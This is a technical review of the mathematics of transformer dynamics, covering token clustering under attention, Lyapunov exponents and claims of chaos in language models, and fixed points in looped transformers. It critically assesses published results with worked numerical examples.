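The collapse speeds up because attention weights depend on differences between tokens. When tokens are similar, their queries are too, so every token receives nearly the same average. This is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are identical hidden states has rank one.

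The bound guarantees collapse only if r starts small enough, but when Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens quickly became almost identical. They caution that the MLPs in these altered networks received inputs very different from those in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much MLPs normally help prevent collapse.

With residual connections, collapse is no longer inevitable. For example, the hidden states never change if all value vectors are zero. But tokens can still cluster, as they do in the particle model, which also adds each update to the previous state.

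### Two tokens on a circle

The case of two tokens on a circle shows how long the convergence can take. If the angle between them is θ, each gives the other the attention weight

w = exp(β cos θ) / (exp(β) + exp(β cos θ))

and turns towards it at speed w sin θ. Both tokens turn, so the angle shrinks at the rate 2w sin θ.

When the tokens are 90 degrees apart, the angle between them shrinks at 1 radian per unit of time for β = 0, but at about 0.00009 for β = 10. With β = 0, the angle shrinks from 90 to 10 degrees in 2.4 units of time. With β = 10, the tokens barely move for a long time and then merge abruptly. The first 30 degrees take about 1,115 units, and the next 50 take about 14.

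The same formula describes two tight groups of equal size, because the group sizes cancel in w. Tokens within a group are close together, so w is near ½ and the gaps between them shrink by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. Nearby tokens therefore gather quickly into groups, which merge much later. Until then, the arrangement is metastable. If one layer counts as one unit of time, a 24-layer network with β = 10 would end long before two groups at 90 degrees had merged.

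Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove this for any number of groups. Suppose the tokens start in several small caps on the sphere, each of height ε, and let α be the largest cosine between points in different caps, after slightly enlarging the caps. If β is large enough, the tokens stay in their enlarged caps until at least time

(ε/n)·exp((1 − α)β)

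and before then the tokens in each cap become almost identical. The guaranteed lifetime grows exponentially with β, and also with the separation 1 − α.

The condition on β is strict. With 1,000 tokens, ε = 0.01 and α = 0, β has to exceed about 21. But in a simulation with five random tokens on a circle and β = 4, two clusters formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356. No arrangement of five tokens in two caps satisfies the theorem's condition at that β, so metastable clusters are probably more common than the theorem implies.

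When β is very large, the two closest groups merge first while the others hardly move, and the energy rises in sudden jumps separated by long plateaus. According to Rigollet, the number of groups calculated in one-dimensional settings is roughly proportional to √β, so quadrupling β about doubles the number.

### The link to synchronization

At β = 0 the angle between two tokens on a circle shrinks at the rate sin θ. This is a special case of the model that Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975 to explain how oscillators fall into step:

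dθ_i/dt = ω_i + (K/n) Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the phase of oscillator i, ω_i is the frequency it would have on its own, and K is the coupling strength. Attention on the circle with β = 0 corresponds to K = 1 and equal frequencies. Oscillators with equal frequencies synchronize from almost any set of starting phases, while those with different frequencies synchronize only if the coupling is strong enough.

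A trained transformer could contain something like different frequencies, because its other components also move the tokens. If these components turn two tokens apart at a constant rate, attention can hold the pair at a fixed angle only if its pull can match that rate. The maximum pull falls from 1 at β = 0 to about 0.24 at β = 10, so when attention is sharper, a slower rotation is enough to keep the tokens from settling at a fixed angle.

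### Putting back the missing parts

With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself. If the value matrix is the identity, this token never moves, and Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, 2024) prove that the later tokens converge to it, whatever the queries and keys are. They also found that tokens can form metastable clusters before they converge. In one simulation, 200 tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150, and these had hardly moved by time 500.

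For other value matrices, the first token usually turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue or towards its opposite. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that if the eigenvalues are positive and all different, every later token ends at one of these two poles. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) addresses this question by deriving how the next token moves once all earlier ones have settled at a pole.

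In November 2026, Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved the conjecture with an example in the plane. The value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, and the first token sits at (1, 0). Yi chose queries and keys such that a second token at (−0.8, 0.6) gives a third of its attention to the first token and the rest to itself. The average of the values is then

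⅓·(8, 0) + ⅔·(−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This is exactly twice the second token's own position, so the token doesn't turn. Yi proves that nearby states return to this arrangement, and about 38% of 20,000 random starts ended at a point off the two poles. In another example, three tokens stay at least 90 degrees apart. The separation in these examples is permanent rather than metastable. However, Yi also proves that if the largest eigenvalue occurs more than once and the rest of the matrix meets a mild condition, every equilibrium other than a single cluster is unstable.

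**Normalization.** The particle model normalizes the hidden states themselves, as the original transformer did. Most current language models normalize only the copy that each block reads, so a token's direction changes more slowly as its hidden state grows longer. When every pair of tokens is separated by the same angle, 1 minus the cosine of that angle eventually falls like exp(−2t) in the original design and like 1/t² in the newer one. At t = 10, these factors are about 0.000000002 and 0.01. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) finds the same contrast between exponential and polynomial clustering without assuming equal angles, and concludes that the newer design makes better use of depth.

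In longer texts, each token gets a smaller share of the attention, and the weights tend to even out. Rigollet describes a sharp threshold for the case where all pairs of tokens have the same cosine ρ. As the number of tokens n grows, attention gives all tokens the same output direction if β is below log(n)/(1 − ρ), and leaves the angles between them unchanged if β is above it. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is about 14 for 1,000 tokens and 28 for a million. This result describes the attention output before the model adds it to the residual stream, so it does not mean that one layer makes the hidden states identical. It helps explain why some models for long texts, including Qwen, scale their attention scores with log n.

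An MLP can move tokens but can't average them. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) reports that the stronger the MLP is, the more it determines where the tokens converge. Its preliminary tests on pretrained language models suggest that the MLP dominates attention only in small regions of the space. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, 2026) shows that with an MLP, stationary arrangements of tokens generally consist of isolated points. Without one, tokens that repel each other can also spread evenly over the sphere.

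These results take the weights as given. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) instead train the MLP in a noisy version of the particle model. The tokens cluster in the early layers and stay clustered through the middle layers, but they can separate again near the end. A single training step is enough to cause this separation.

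Mathematicians often model random weights that differ from layer to layer as noise, which can help or hinder clustering. For a two-token model, *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) proves that the tokens merge if the noise strength ε satisfies ε² < 2·exp(−β), and end up at opposite points of the sphere if ε² is larger. At β = 10, the threshold is only ε ≈ 0.01. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) studies how noise shared by all tokens can bring them together.

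### Trained networks

The clearest sign of clustering in a trained network comes from ALBERT, a relative of BERT that fits the theory unusually well because it has no causal mask and uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through it and computed the inner products between its tokens. Over 24 layers, more and more of these came close to 1, the value for tokens that point in the same direction. The clustering became stronger when they continued to 48 layers. However, this evidence comes from only one paragraph, and the additional layers take the network beyond its normal depth.

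GPT-2 is a harder test because it has a causal mask and different weights in each block. Farid scaled every hidden state to length 1, averaged them over the tokens of a prompt, and used the length of the average to measure alignment. This length is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way, and about 1/√n if n of them point in unrelated directions. Across 20 prompts, alignment in a GPT-2 with random weights rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve blocks. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

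The rise with random weights agrees with the theory, but attention may not be the only cause. The activation function in GPT-2's MLPs has a positive average output, so a random MLP also adds a similar vector to every token. Running the random network with its attention switched off would show how much of the rise comes from the MLPs.

The result for the trained model rules out a steady collapse to one point, at least for these prompts. The tokens could still be forming several clusters, as the theory predicts for a network of limited depth when β is large. Tokens can gather into separate groups without changing the length of their average. For example, two equal groups at opposite points have an alignment of 0. A histogram of inner products, like the one for ALBERT, would be a better test.

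Training should also discourage complete collapse in a language model. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token at every position of a text, and identical final hidden states would produce identical predictions. Isobe and colleagues derive an escape from clustering near the last layers, which would fit this requirement. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and the MLPs may act like different natural frequencies in the Kuramoto model, but has not tested this.

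### Massive activations and attention sinks

In the causal version of the theory, the first token acts as an anchor for the others. In trained language models, the first token is also usually among a few whose hidden states have some coordinates that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and nearly independent of the input. These coordinates are called massive activations. Many attention heads also put much of their weight on such a token regardless of its meaning, which makes it an attention sink. Farid proposes that the two phenomena together can be read as a near fixed point of the dynamics across layers.

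Such a state could be so constant for simpler reasons. The first token attends only to itself, so its state is the same in every text that begins with the same marker. The state's size also makes its direction hard to change. An update of length 10 turns a state of length 1,000 by at most 0.6 degrees. To show that the state is an attracting fixed point, one would have to alter the massive coordinates at one layer and check whether later layers restore them.

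An attention sink also need not draw other tokens towards it. In the particle model, attending to a token means moving towards it, because each token's value is its own position. In a trained transformer, the value is a separate vector, and if the sink's value vector is short, a head that attends mostly to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Sinks might therefore slow clustering by letting heads leave the tokens nearly unchanged.

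## Sensitivity to small changes: Jacobians, Lyapunov exponents and chaos

Whether two nearly identical runs of a model stay close together is a separate question from whether the tokens of one text cluster. A tiny change to the vectors of a prompt may fade, persist, or grow until the two runs have little in common. Several researchers have found strong growth in language models and called the models chaotic. The Lyapunov exponent is an exact measure of this growth, but growth alone does not make a system chaotic.

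### Measuring how fast differences grow

A layer's Jacobian turns a small difference at the layer's input into the resulting difference at its output. The effect of K layers in a row is the product of their Jacobians, J_K ⋯ J_2 J_1, each computed at the state that the layer receives. The largest singular value of this product, s, is the factor by which the layers stretch a disturbance in the most sensitive direction. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of that growth:

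Λ_K = (1/K) log s

For example, if ten layers together stretch a disturbance by a factor of 100, the exponent is 0.46, which means the disturbance grows by an average of 58% per layer. The other singular values give the exponents of less sensitive directions.

The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this quantity as K goes to infinity. A forward pass ends after a few dozen layers, so only the finite-time version exists for a transformer's depth, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026). *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) notes that over short times the result can depend strongly on the choice of starting disturbances, which hardly matters in the infinite limit.

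A chaotic system is sensitive in this sense, but its trajectories also stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating pattern. The rule x → 2x has an exponent of log 2, or 0.69, but it isn't chaotic because its trajectories grow without bound. The rule x → 1.5x − 1 has an exponent of 0.41 at its fixed point, but the trajectory there isn't chaotic because the state never changes. Doubling x and dropping the whole-number part after each step does give a chaotic system. The exponent is still 0.69, so two starting points 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps, but the state stays between 0 and 1 and almost no trajectory ever repeats. Similarly, Jones calls a feedback loop chaotic only if its largest exponent is positive and a search finds no period.

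### Growth when every eigenvalue is below one

At a fixed point of an autonomous system, eigenvalues smaller than 1 in absolute value mean that small disturbances eventually die out. They may grow a great deal first. Consider the matrix A with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), whose eigenvalues are both 0.5. Repeated application of A to the vector (0, 1) gives

(10, 0.5), (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125), (5, 0.063), …

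The vector becomes ten times longer in one step and doesn't fall below its original length until the eighth. The finite-time exponent of A is 2.3 over one step, 0.01 over seven steps and −0.16 over ten, and it approaches log 0.5 = −0.69 as the number of steps grows. Measurements over only the first five steps would therefore show growth, even though the eigenvalues imply decay.

This happens because A is non-normal. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the sizes of its eigenvalues determine how much it can stretch a vector. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal. A stretches disturbances along the second coordinate most, but the result points almost entirely along the first coordinate, which A shrinks by half. In a network with few layers, this temporary growth can matter more than the long-run behaviour that eigenvalues describe.

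### Order and chaos in random networks

Chaos entered the study of neural networks through random weights. Haim Sompolinsky and colleagues found a chaotic phase in random recurrent networks in 1988. In 2016 Ben Poole and colleagues found a similar transition over the layers of deep networks without recurrence. In a wide network with random weights, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two similar inputs by

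χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(z)²]

where σ_w² is the scaled variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and the average is over a normally distributed input z. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and different inputs end up alike. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase and similar inputs end up far apart. At χ = 0.9, 50 layers reduce the squared distance to 0.5% of its original value, while at χ = 1.1 they increase it 117-fold, as long as the distance stays small.

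Both phases destroy information about how inputs relate to each other. Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the depth to which signals can propagate grows without limit as χ approaches 1, so very deep networks of this kind are trainable only close to the transition, at the "edge of chaos". According to Jaca and colleagues, residual connections soften the transition by replacing exponential growth or decay with slower, polynomial changes. All these results describe networks with random weights, before training.

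### The Jacobians of trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each Jacobian (4,096 × 4,096 for Llama) is the exact derivative of an isolated block that receives only that token. The attention weight is therefore always 1, so these Jacobians leave out any effect a disturbance has by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to.

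For each layer, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that the average Jacobian stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. They describe this as a shift from rotation-dominated to nearly symmetric layers. "Rotation" is a loose term, since a pure rotation is a normal matrix and the early layers are far from normal. Like A, these layers stretch a disturbance along one direction and send the result out along another.

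Much of the symmetry in the late layers comes from the residual connection, which adds the identity matrix to every Jacobian. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. With depth, the block's own contribution mainly shrinks relative to the whole Jacobian, from 0.96 to 0.52, so the identity makes up more of the Jacobian.

OLMo's developers published its weights from before training, which provide a control with the same architecture. In the untrained model, almost every layer is nearly symmetric, with an average overlap of 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. Training lowers these averages to 0.65 and 0.86. The late layers are therefore nearly symmetric mostly because of the architecture, while earlier layers become strongly non-normal during training.

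**Effective rank.** Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and measured how many directions dominate the product. If s_i are its singular values and p_i = s_i² / Σ_j s_j², the effective rank is

exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

A matrix that stretches k directions equally and removes all others has an effective rank of k. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, but all 32 layers together have an effective rank of 6.7. Gemma's 42 layers together have an effective rank of 5.9.

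Llama's effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the model's response to small disturbances. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude from it that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive the whole network, but it does not show that the information in the others is lost. A network that stretched seven directions by a factor of 1,000 and passed all the others on unchanged would have an effective rank of about 7.1, although no direction had shrunk.

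In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product falls from about 326 before training to 42 after it, a factor of eight. The true difference may be larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 strongest directions of each product to save computation, so the untrained value could not have exceeded 512.

**Removing non-normality.** To find the cause of this narrowing, they split each average Jacobian into a part that contains its eigenvalues and a part that makes it non-normal. For A, the non-normal part is the number 10. Setting it to zero leaves a matrix that halves every vector, and the effective rank rises from 1 to 2. Removing the non-normal part from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling that part lowered the rank to 2.5. OLMo and Gemma responded in the same way, but untrained OLMo hardly changed.

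The narrowing depends on a specific structure that training creates in the non-normal part, not just on that part's size. Replacing that part in Llama with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216. But 45 is still a small fraction of 4,096, so the eigenvalues must account for some of the narrowing too. These results are calculations on a chain of averaged matrices, and nobody ran the altered model on text.

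**Complex eigenvalues.** Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, in every model and at every layer. They infer that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth, because a pair of complex eigenvalues describes a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors as well as stretching them.

A random matrix would give almost the same figure. For an n × n matrix with independent, normally distributed entries, the expected number of real eigenvalues is about √(2n/π). For n = 4,096 that is 51, so 98.8% of the eigenvalues are complex. For a random matrix of Gemma's size, n = 2,560, the figure is 98.4%. Adding the identity matrix shifts every eigenvalue by 1, so the count doesn't change. The count also doesn't measure how far each pair rotates a vector, because any eigenvalue with an imaginary part above 0.000001 is counted as complex.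 An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.001i turns a vector by less than a tenth of a degree per layer. Comparing the angles with those of a random matrix would be more informative.

These eigenvalues are also harder to interpret because they come from the average of 1,000 Jacobians. If one Jacobian rotates a plane by 90 degrees and another rotates it by −90 degrees, each preserves all lengths, but their average is zero. Ostrow and colleagues analysed an interpretability method that averages Jacobians over texts and token positions. They show that the singular values of an average Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual ones, and illustrate this with four open models. They also prove that such an average favours directions that combine strong growth with a similar response across texts and positions. An average over texts may therefore describe what a layer does consistently and miss much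 of what it does for a particular text.

### More sensitive layers, less aligned

Farid tracked Lyapunov exponents during the training of two small Pythia models, with 6 and 12 layers. He treated the hidden states of a 16-token text as one state, so his Jacobians include attention between tokens. For each layer, he took the logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value and subtracted the growth in the state's norm, so the result measures how much a small change can grow relative to the state.

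During training, the average exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. An exponent of 2.17 means that a layer stretches its most sensitive direction almost ninefold relative to the state's length. The exponent of the whole stack changed much less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one.

The difference arises because successive layers stretch different directions. Farid measured this by dividing the stack's total growth by the growth that would result if every layer stretched the same disturbance as much as it could. Two applications of A have a ratio of 0.5, since the first stretches a disturbance tenfold and the second adds nothing. Over training, the ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger. Fernando and Guitchounts found little alignment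 in larger models as well. In Llama, the overlap between one layer's strongest output directions and the directions the next layer stretches most is about what random directions would give.

Farid did not correct the whole-stack exponent for the growing length of the hidden states. His figures for the 12-layer model imply that this length grows at a rate of about 0.5 per layer. Subtracting this rate leaves an exponent of roughly 0.1. Relative to the length of the hidden state, the entire network then stretches even the most sensitive disturbance only a few-fold, compared with a factor of nine for a single layer. One therefore cannot infer the sensitivity of a network from that of its layers.

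A model also needs some sensitivity, because to give different answers to two similar inputs it has to amplify the difference between them. Farid describes work by Ludvig Storm and colleagues, who computed Lyapunov exponents for trained classifiers and found ridges of high values along the borders between classes. The sharp boundaries between activation plateaus in language models probably reflect the same requirement.

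### Where in the network disturbances grow

Jaca and colleagues measured how small disturbances grow or shrink across the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, and repeated this part of the study on Phi-4-mini. A disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. In every layer, both attention and the MLP could stretch some disturbance. Normalization counteracts this by removing the part of a disturbance parallel to the hidden state and dividing the rest by the state's length.

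Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, report nearly the opposite pattern in a 40-layer Qwen model, with mostly convergence in shallow layers and divergence in deep ones. They used a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", which allows for a limited number of layers with different weights, and concluded that deep layers contain chaotic regions.

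Their measurement cannot support this conclusion. They changed one coordinate of one token's hidden state slightly and labelled each coordinate of a later layer divergent if it changed by more than that amount. This method can miss a disturbance that spreads across many coordinates. If the disturbance keeps its total length but spreads evenly over 5,120 coordinates, each one changes by only 1.4% of the original amount, and the method labels all of them convergent. A shallow layer that spreads a disturbance would therefore look stable even if it made the disturbance several times longer. The published maps also show only one input, the sentence "Cats are animals".

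In a second experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the numbers in each layer's output to zero. Accuracy on about 11,500 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This is a surprisingly large effect, since the change would alter each hidden state by less than 1% of its length if the coordinates were normally distributed. However, the experiment alters the output of all 40 layers rather than making one small change to the initial state, so it measures robustness to repeated damage, not the sensitivity to initial conditions that Li and colleagues infer from it.

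### Hidden differences that suddenly change a word

The most direct test of chaos in generated text also comes from Jaca and colleagues. They added a random vector with a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the embeddings of a prompt, then let the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so any difference between two runs comes from the added vector or from rounding.

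In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical tokens and differed only in their hidden states, and this difference sometimes shrank. At some step the runs produced different tokens. The texts then diverged quickly, until the distance between their hidden states stopped growing.

Chaos would make the distance grow exponentially before it levels off, but exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that the discrete choice of tokens prevents a reliable estimate of the exponent, so they use the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

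This number can be finite even if the hidden difference never grows. Suppose the disturbance shifts the gap between the top two logits by about 0.001 at every step. Eventually the top two logits will be closer than that, and the two runs will choose different tokens. Halving the disturbance doubles the expected number of tokens before this split if the difference stays constant. If the difference grows exponentially, halving the disturbance only delays the split by a fixed number of tokens, log 2 divided by the exponent. Measuring the time to the split over a wide range of disturbances could therefore distinguish exponential growth from a constant difference.

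Numerical precision limits such a test. Jaca and colleagues report that 16-bit arithmetic alone produces differences of about 0.0005 in the hidden states, which is close to the lengths of the disturbances in their main experiments (0.00035 and 0.0004). They found that the middle layers still responded in proportion to disturbances of this size, but repeating the runs in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the divergence comes from rounding.

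Jaca and colleagues also limited how many recent tokens each position could attend to. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged, because nothing passes between positions. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they often never diverged, because the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed a token. With large windows, they diverged again, but later. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the disturbance forward, as it must in any transformer.

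The result for medium windows is evidence against chaos in the hidden states. In a model with L layers and a window of w tokens, the last hidden state depends on at most the latest L(w − 1) + 1 tokens. Once both runs have produced that many identical tokens, the difference between them is zero, apart from rounding. A single disturbance therefore disappears unless it changes a generated token before that point, whereas in a chaotic system it would keep growing without further input. With full attention, the disturbed prompt stays in the KV cache and the model attends to it again for every new token, so the experiment is closer to a small permanent change in the input than to a disturbance of the initial state.

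The study gives good evidence that an imperceptible change can lead to a completely different answer, but its evidence for chaos is much weaker. Normalization keeps hidden states bounded for any text, so their boundedness is not evidence of chaos, and greedy decoding with a limited context must eventually repeat itself. The results on generated text also come from just one small model.

### Recurrence plots and correlation dimension

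Two further methods test for chaos in a single trajectory. A recurrence plot is a grid with a mark at (i, j) whenever the states at times i and j are close together. Periodic motion produces long diagonal lines because each cycle retraces the one before it. Noise produces scattered points. Chaotic motion typically produces many short diagonals because two stretches of the trajectory stay close for a while and then separate.

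Jaca and colleagues plotted the newest token's hidden state after the first and last layers. The first layer gave mostly scattered points, while the last gave short diagonals of varying length, which they interpreted as a sign of chaos. But any text that returns to a topic or reuses a phrase will produce short diagonals, whatever generates it. Farid found that the median share of marked points lying on diagonals in GPT-2's output was 67% at a temperature of 0.3, 32% at 0.9 and 17% at 1.6. Diagonals are thus common even when a random draw selects every token. A useful control would be to run the model on human-written text, where its predictions don't affect what comes next.

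The correlation dimension describes how a trajectory fills space. It is the exponent D for which C(ε), the fraction of pairs of points closer than ε, grows like ε^D. Doubling ε doubles C(ε) for points along a line (D = 1) and quadruples it for points spread over a plane (D = 2). Strange attractors often have a fractional dimension. Jaca and colleagues found that first-layer states behave much like random vectors, while last-layer states have a dimension far below 1,536, the number of coordinates in the space. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this pattern in the last layer.

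A low dimension isn't specific to chaos either. A random walk in a high-dimensional space has dimension 2, although every step is random. In Jaca and colleagues' own data, the model's table of roughly 150,000 token embeddings also has a much lower dimension than random vectors, even though a table has no dynamics. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle also argued in 1992 that N points cannot establish a dimension above about 2·log₁₀N, which is about 7 for the 3,096 tokens that fit in the model's context. Jaca and colleagues treat the dimension as a sign of structure rather than a precise estimate, which is all the data allow.

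### The edge of chaos in repeated attention

Lyapunov exponents are easier to interpret if the same rule applies at every step. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied networks that apply a single attention layer repeatedly:

x → normalize(x + η(c + attention(x)))

Here c encodes the input and η is the step size. They trained such networks with 16 repetitions to solve Sudoku puzzles and compared versions with different step sizes and weights. Only networks with normalization and a Lyapunov exponent close to zero reached high accuracy. Networks with an energy function that forces them to converge had negative exponents and did worse.

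This makes sense for a puzzle in which each digit constrains many others. If the exponent is strongly negative, the differences between partial solutions soon disappear, and if it is strongly positive, small errors grow until they dominate. Normalization helps keep the exponent near zero because it divides every disturbance by the length of the state.

The best networks had a slightly positive exponent of about 0.1, and Tomihari and Karakida describe these networks as chaotic. The practical effect is modest, because an exponent of 0.1 stretches a disturbance by a factor of five over 16 repetitions. The evidence linking the exponent to accuracy is partly correlational, though they also tested the link by changing the training. A penalty that kept the largest singular values of the attention weights near 1 improved accuracy, while one that pushed the network towards an energy function reduced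 it.

Tomihari and Karakida measured similar exponents in image classification and language modelling, but their networks lack the MLPs, causal mask and positional encoding that looped language models normally have.

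## Fixed points and cycles in transformers that reuse their layers

A looped language model can repeat the same block of layers as many times as needed, so terms such as fixed point, basin of attraction and limit cycle have their textbook meaning, and experiments can show whether a given model has them. A few designs lack this advantage. For example, the block in the depth-recurrent transformer from *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) also receives a vector encoding the pass number, so the update rule changes with each pass.

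### How a looped transformer works

Most looped models have three parts. Entry layers, called the prelude, run once and turn the text into vectors e. A shared block then updates a state z, which often starts as random noise:

z(r+1) = F(z(r), e)

Exit layers, called the coda, turn the final state into logits. The repeated use of e, known as input injection, lets the fixed point depend on the text. For example, repeating the rule x → 0.5x + e makes every starting value converge to 2e. If the rule were x → 0.5x and e were only the starting value, every input would converge to 0.

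In 2018, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applies one shared layer repeatedly and learns when to stop. In 2019, Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced the deep equilibrium model, which replaces the repeated passes with a numerical solver that looks for a state satisfying z = F(z, e). *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) applied looping at a larger scale in Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn has two entry layers, four shared layers and two exit layers, and the number of passes through the shared layers varied during training, averaging 32. More passes improved its results, especially in mathematics and coding.

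*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra pass adds the compute of a full run through the block, and that standard implementations store separate keys and values for every pass. The block's KV cache therefore grows in proportion to the number of passes.

### A fixed point of the block is a cycle through its layers

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four models for convergence in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They ran each model for 128 passes on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They treated the state after the last pass as an approximate fixed point and measured each earlier state's distance from it. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, in Parcae (a looped model designed for stability), and in a Llama model that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop. Ouro's state, however, kept drifting. Ouro was trained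 with four passes and no input injection.

Comparing each state only with the previous one would have hidden this drift, because Ouro's steps also shrink. Shrinking steps do not imply convergence. For example, a number that grows by 1/r on pass r grows without limit, even though its steps fall below 0.01 after 100 passes.

When a block converges, the state can still change from layer to layer inside it. Suppose the first layer adds 2 and the second halves the result. The block then maps x to (x + 2)/2, which has a fixed point at 2, but on every pass the state goes from 2 to 4 and back. Blayney and colleagues prove the general result for any number of layers. If X is a fixed point of the whole block, then B_k(…B_2(B_1(X))…) = X. Applying B_1 to both sides shows that Y = B_1(X) is a fixed point of the same layers in the order 2, 3, …, k, 1. Repeating this for each layer shows that the state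 after any given layer is the same on every pass, though it can differ between layers. In a limit cycle of the block, by contrast, the block's output would itself alternate from pass to pass.

### What makes a loop settle

Blayney and colleagues also ran networks with random weights. Most designs settled with input injection, but none did without it. The arrangement of normalization layers used in Ouro remained unstable even with injection. In one design without injection, the states grew without bound, so each new update barely changed their direction, and the design appeared to converge when only direction was measured. The same dilution can make a displaced state in an ordinary transformer seem to recover.

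To explain the effect of injection, they write the update as

x(r+1) = A·x(r) + B·e + N(x(r), e)

where N is the nonlinear part. If N is left out, the state converges when every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, and its eigenvalues are exactly 1. In three retrofitted models, the largest was between 0.45 and 0.52. However, N also moves the state, so A alone does not decide the matter. With A = 1 and N = −0.5x, the state converges, and with A = 0.5 and N = x, it grows.

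A controlled experiment by Blayney and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, replacing A with a single number. When that number was 0.25, perplexity (lower means better text prediction) stayed steady beyond 16 passes. When it was 1, the states kept growing and perplexity rose.

Training, as well as design, affects how a model performs when it runs for extra passes. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained 100-million-parameter models with Huginn's design. A model trained with exactly five passes had a perplexity of 20.6 at five passes and 26.1 at 64. When the number of passes in training varied around an average of five, perplexity hardly changed, from 21.5 at five passes to 21.2 at 64.

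They could also stabilize a model with a fixed number of passes by computing gradients through only the last two. Perplexity was then 22.3 at five passes and 22.7 at 64. They argue that training can no longer give each early pass a special role. The last two passes have to work from whatever state they receive, which favours states that further passes leave unchanged. The drawback is that perplexity at five passes is worse than when gradients are computed through every pass.

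### Tokens settle at different depths

To find out when individual tokens settle, Huang and colleagues measured how much each token's state h changes in one pass, relative to its length:

ρ(r) = |h(r) − h(r−1)| / |h(r−1)|

A token's convergence depth is the first pass from which ρ stays below 2% for the rest of the run. The median was 7 passes in a model trained with an average of 5 passes, and 11 in one trained with an average of 25. In both models, over 99% of tokens converged within 64 passes. A token's position in the text had little influence on its convergence depth, and some tokens converged before tokens that came earlier in the text.

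A later token can fall below the threshold before earlier ones if it puts little attention weight on the tokens that are still changing. In general it can't stop completely before they do, because it reads them through attention, so its update rule changes from pass to pass until their keys and values settle. Huang and colleagues prove that the token reaches the same fixed point whether it reads the changing keys and values or only the final ones. The proof requires that the earlier keys and values converge, that the update contracts the current token's state by at least a fixed factor, and that small changes in the keys and values have limited effects.

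A program can therefore discard the keys and values from all passes but the last. At five passes, this reduces the cache to a third of its size. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 50.3% to 47.9% in a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a varying number of passes, and from 50.6% to 21.2% in one trained with exactly five.

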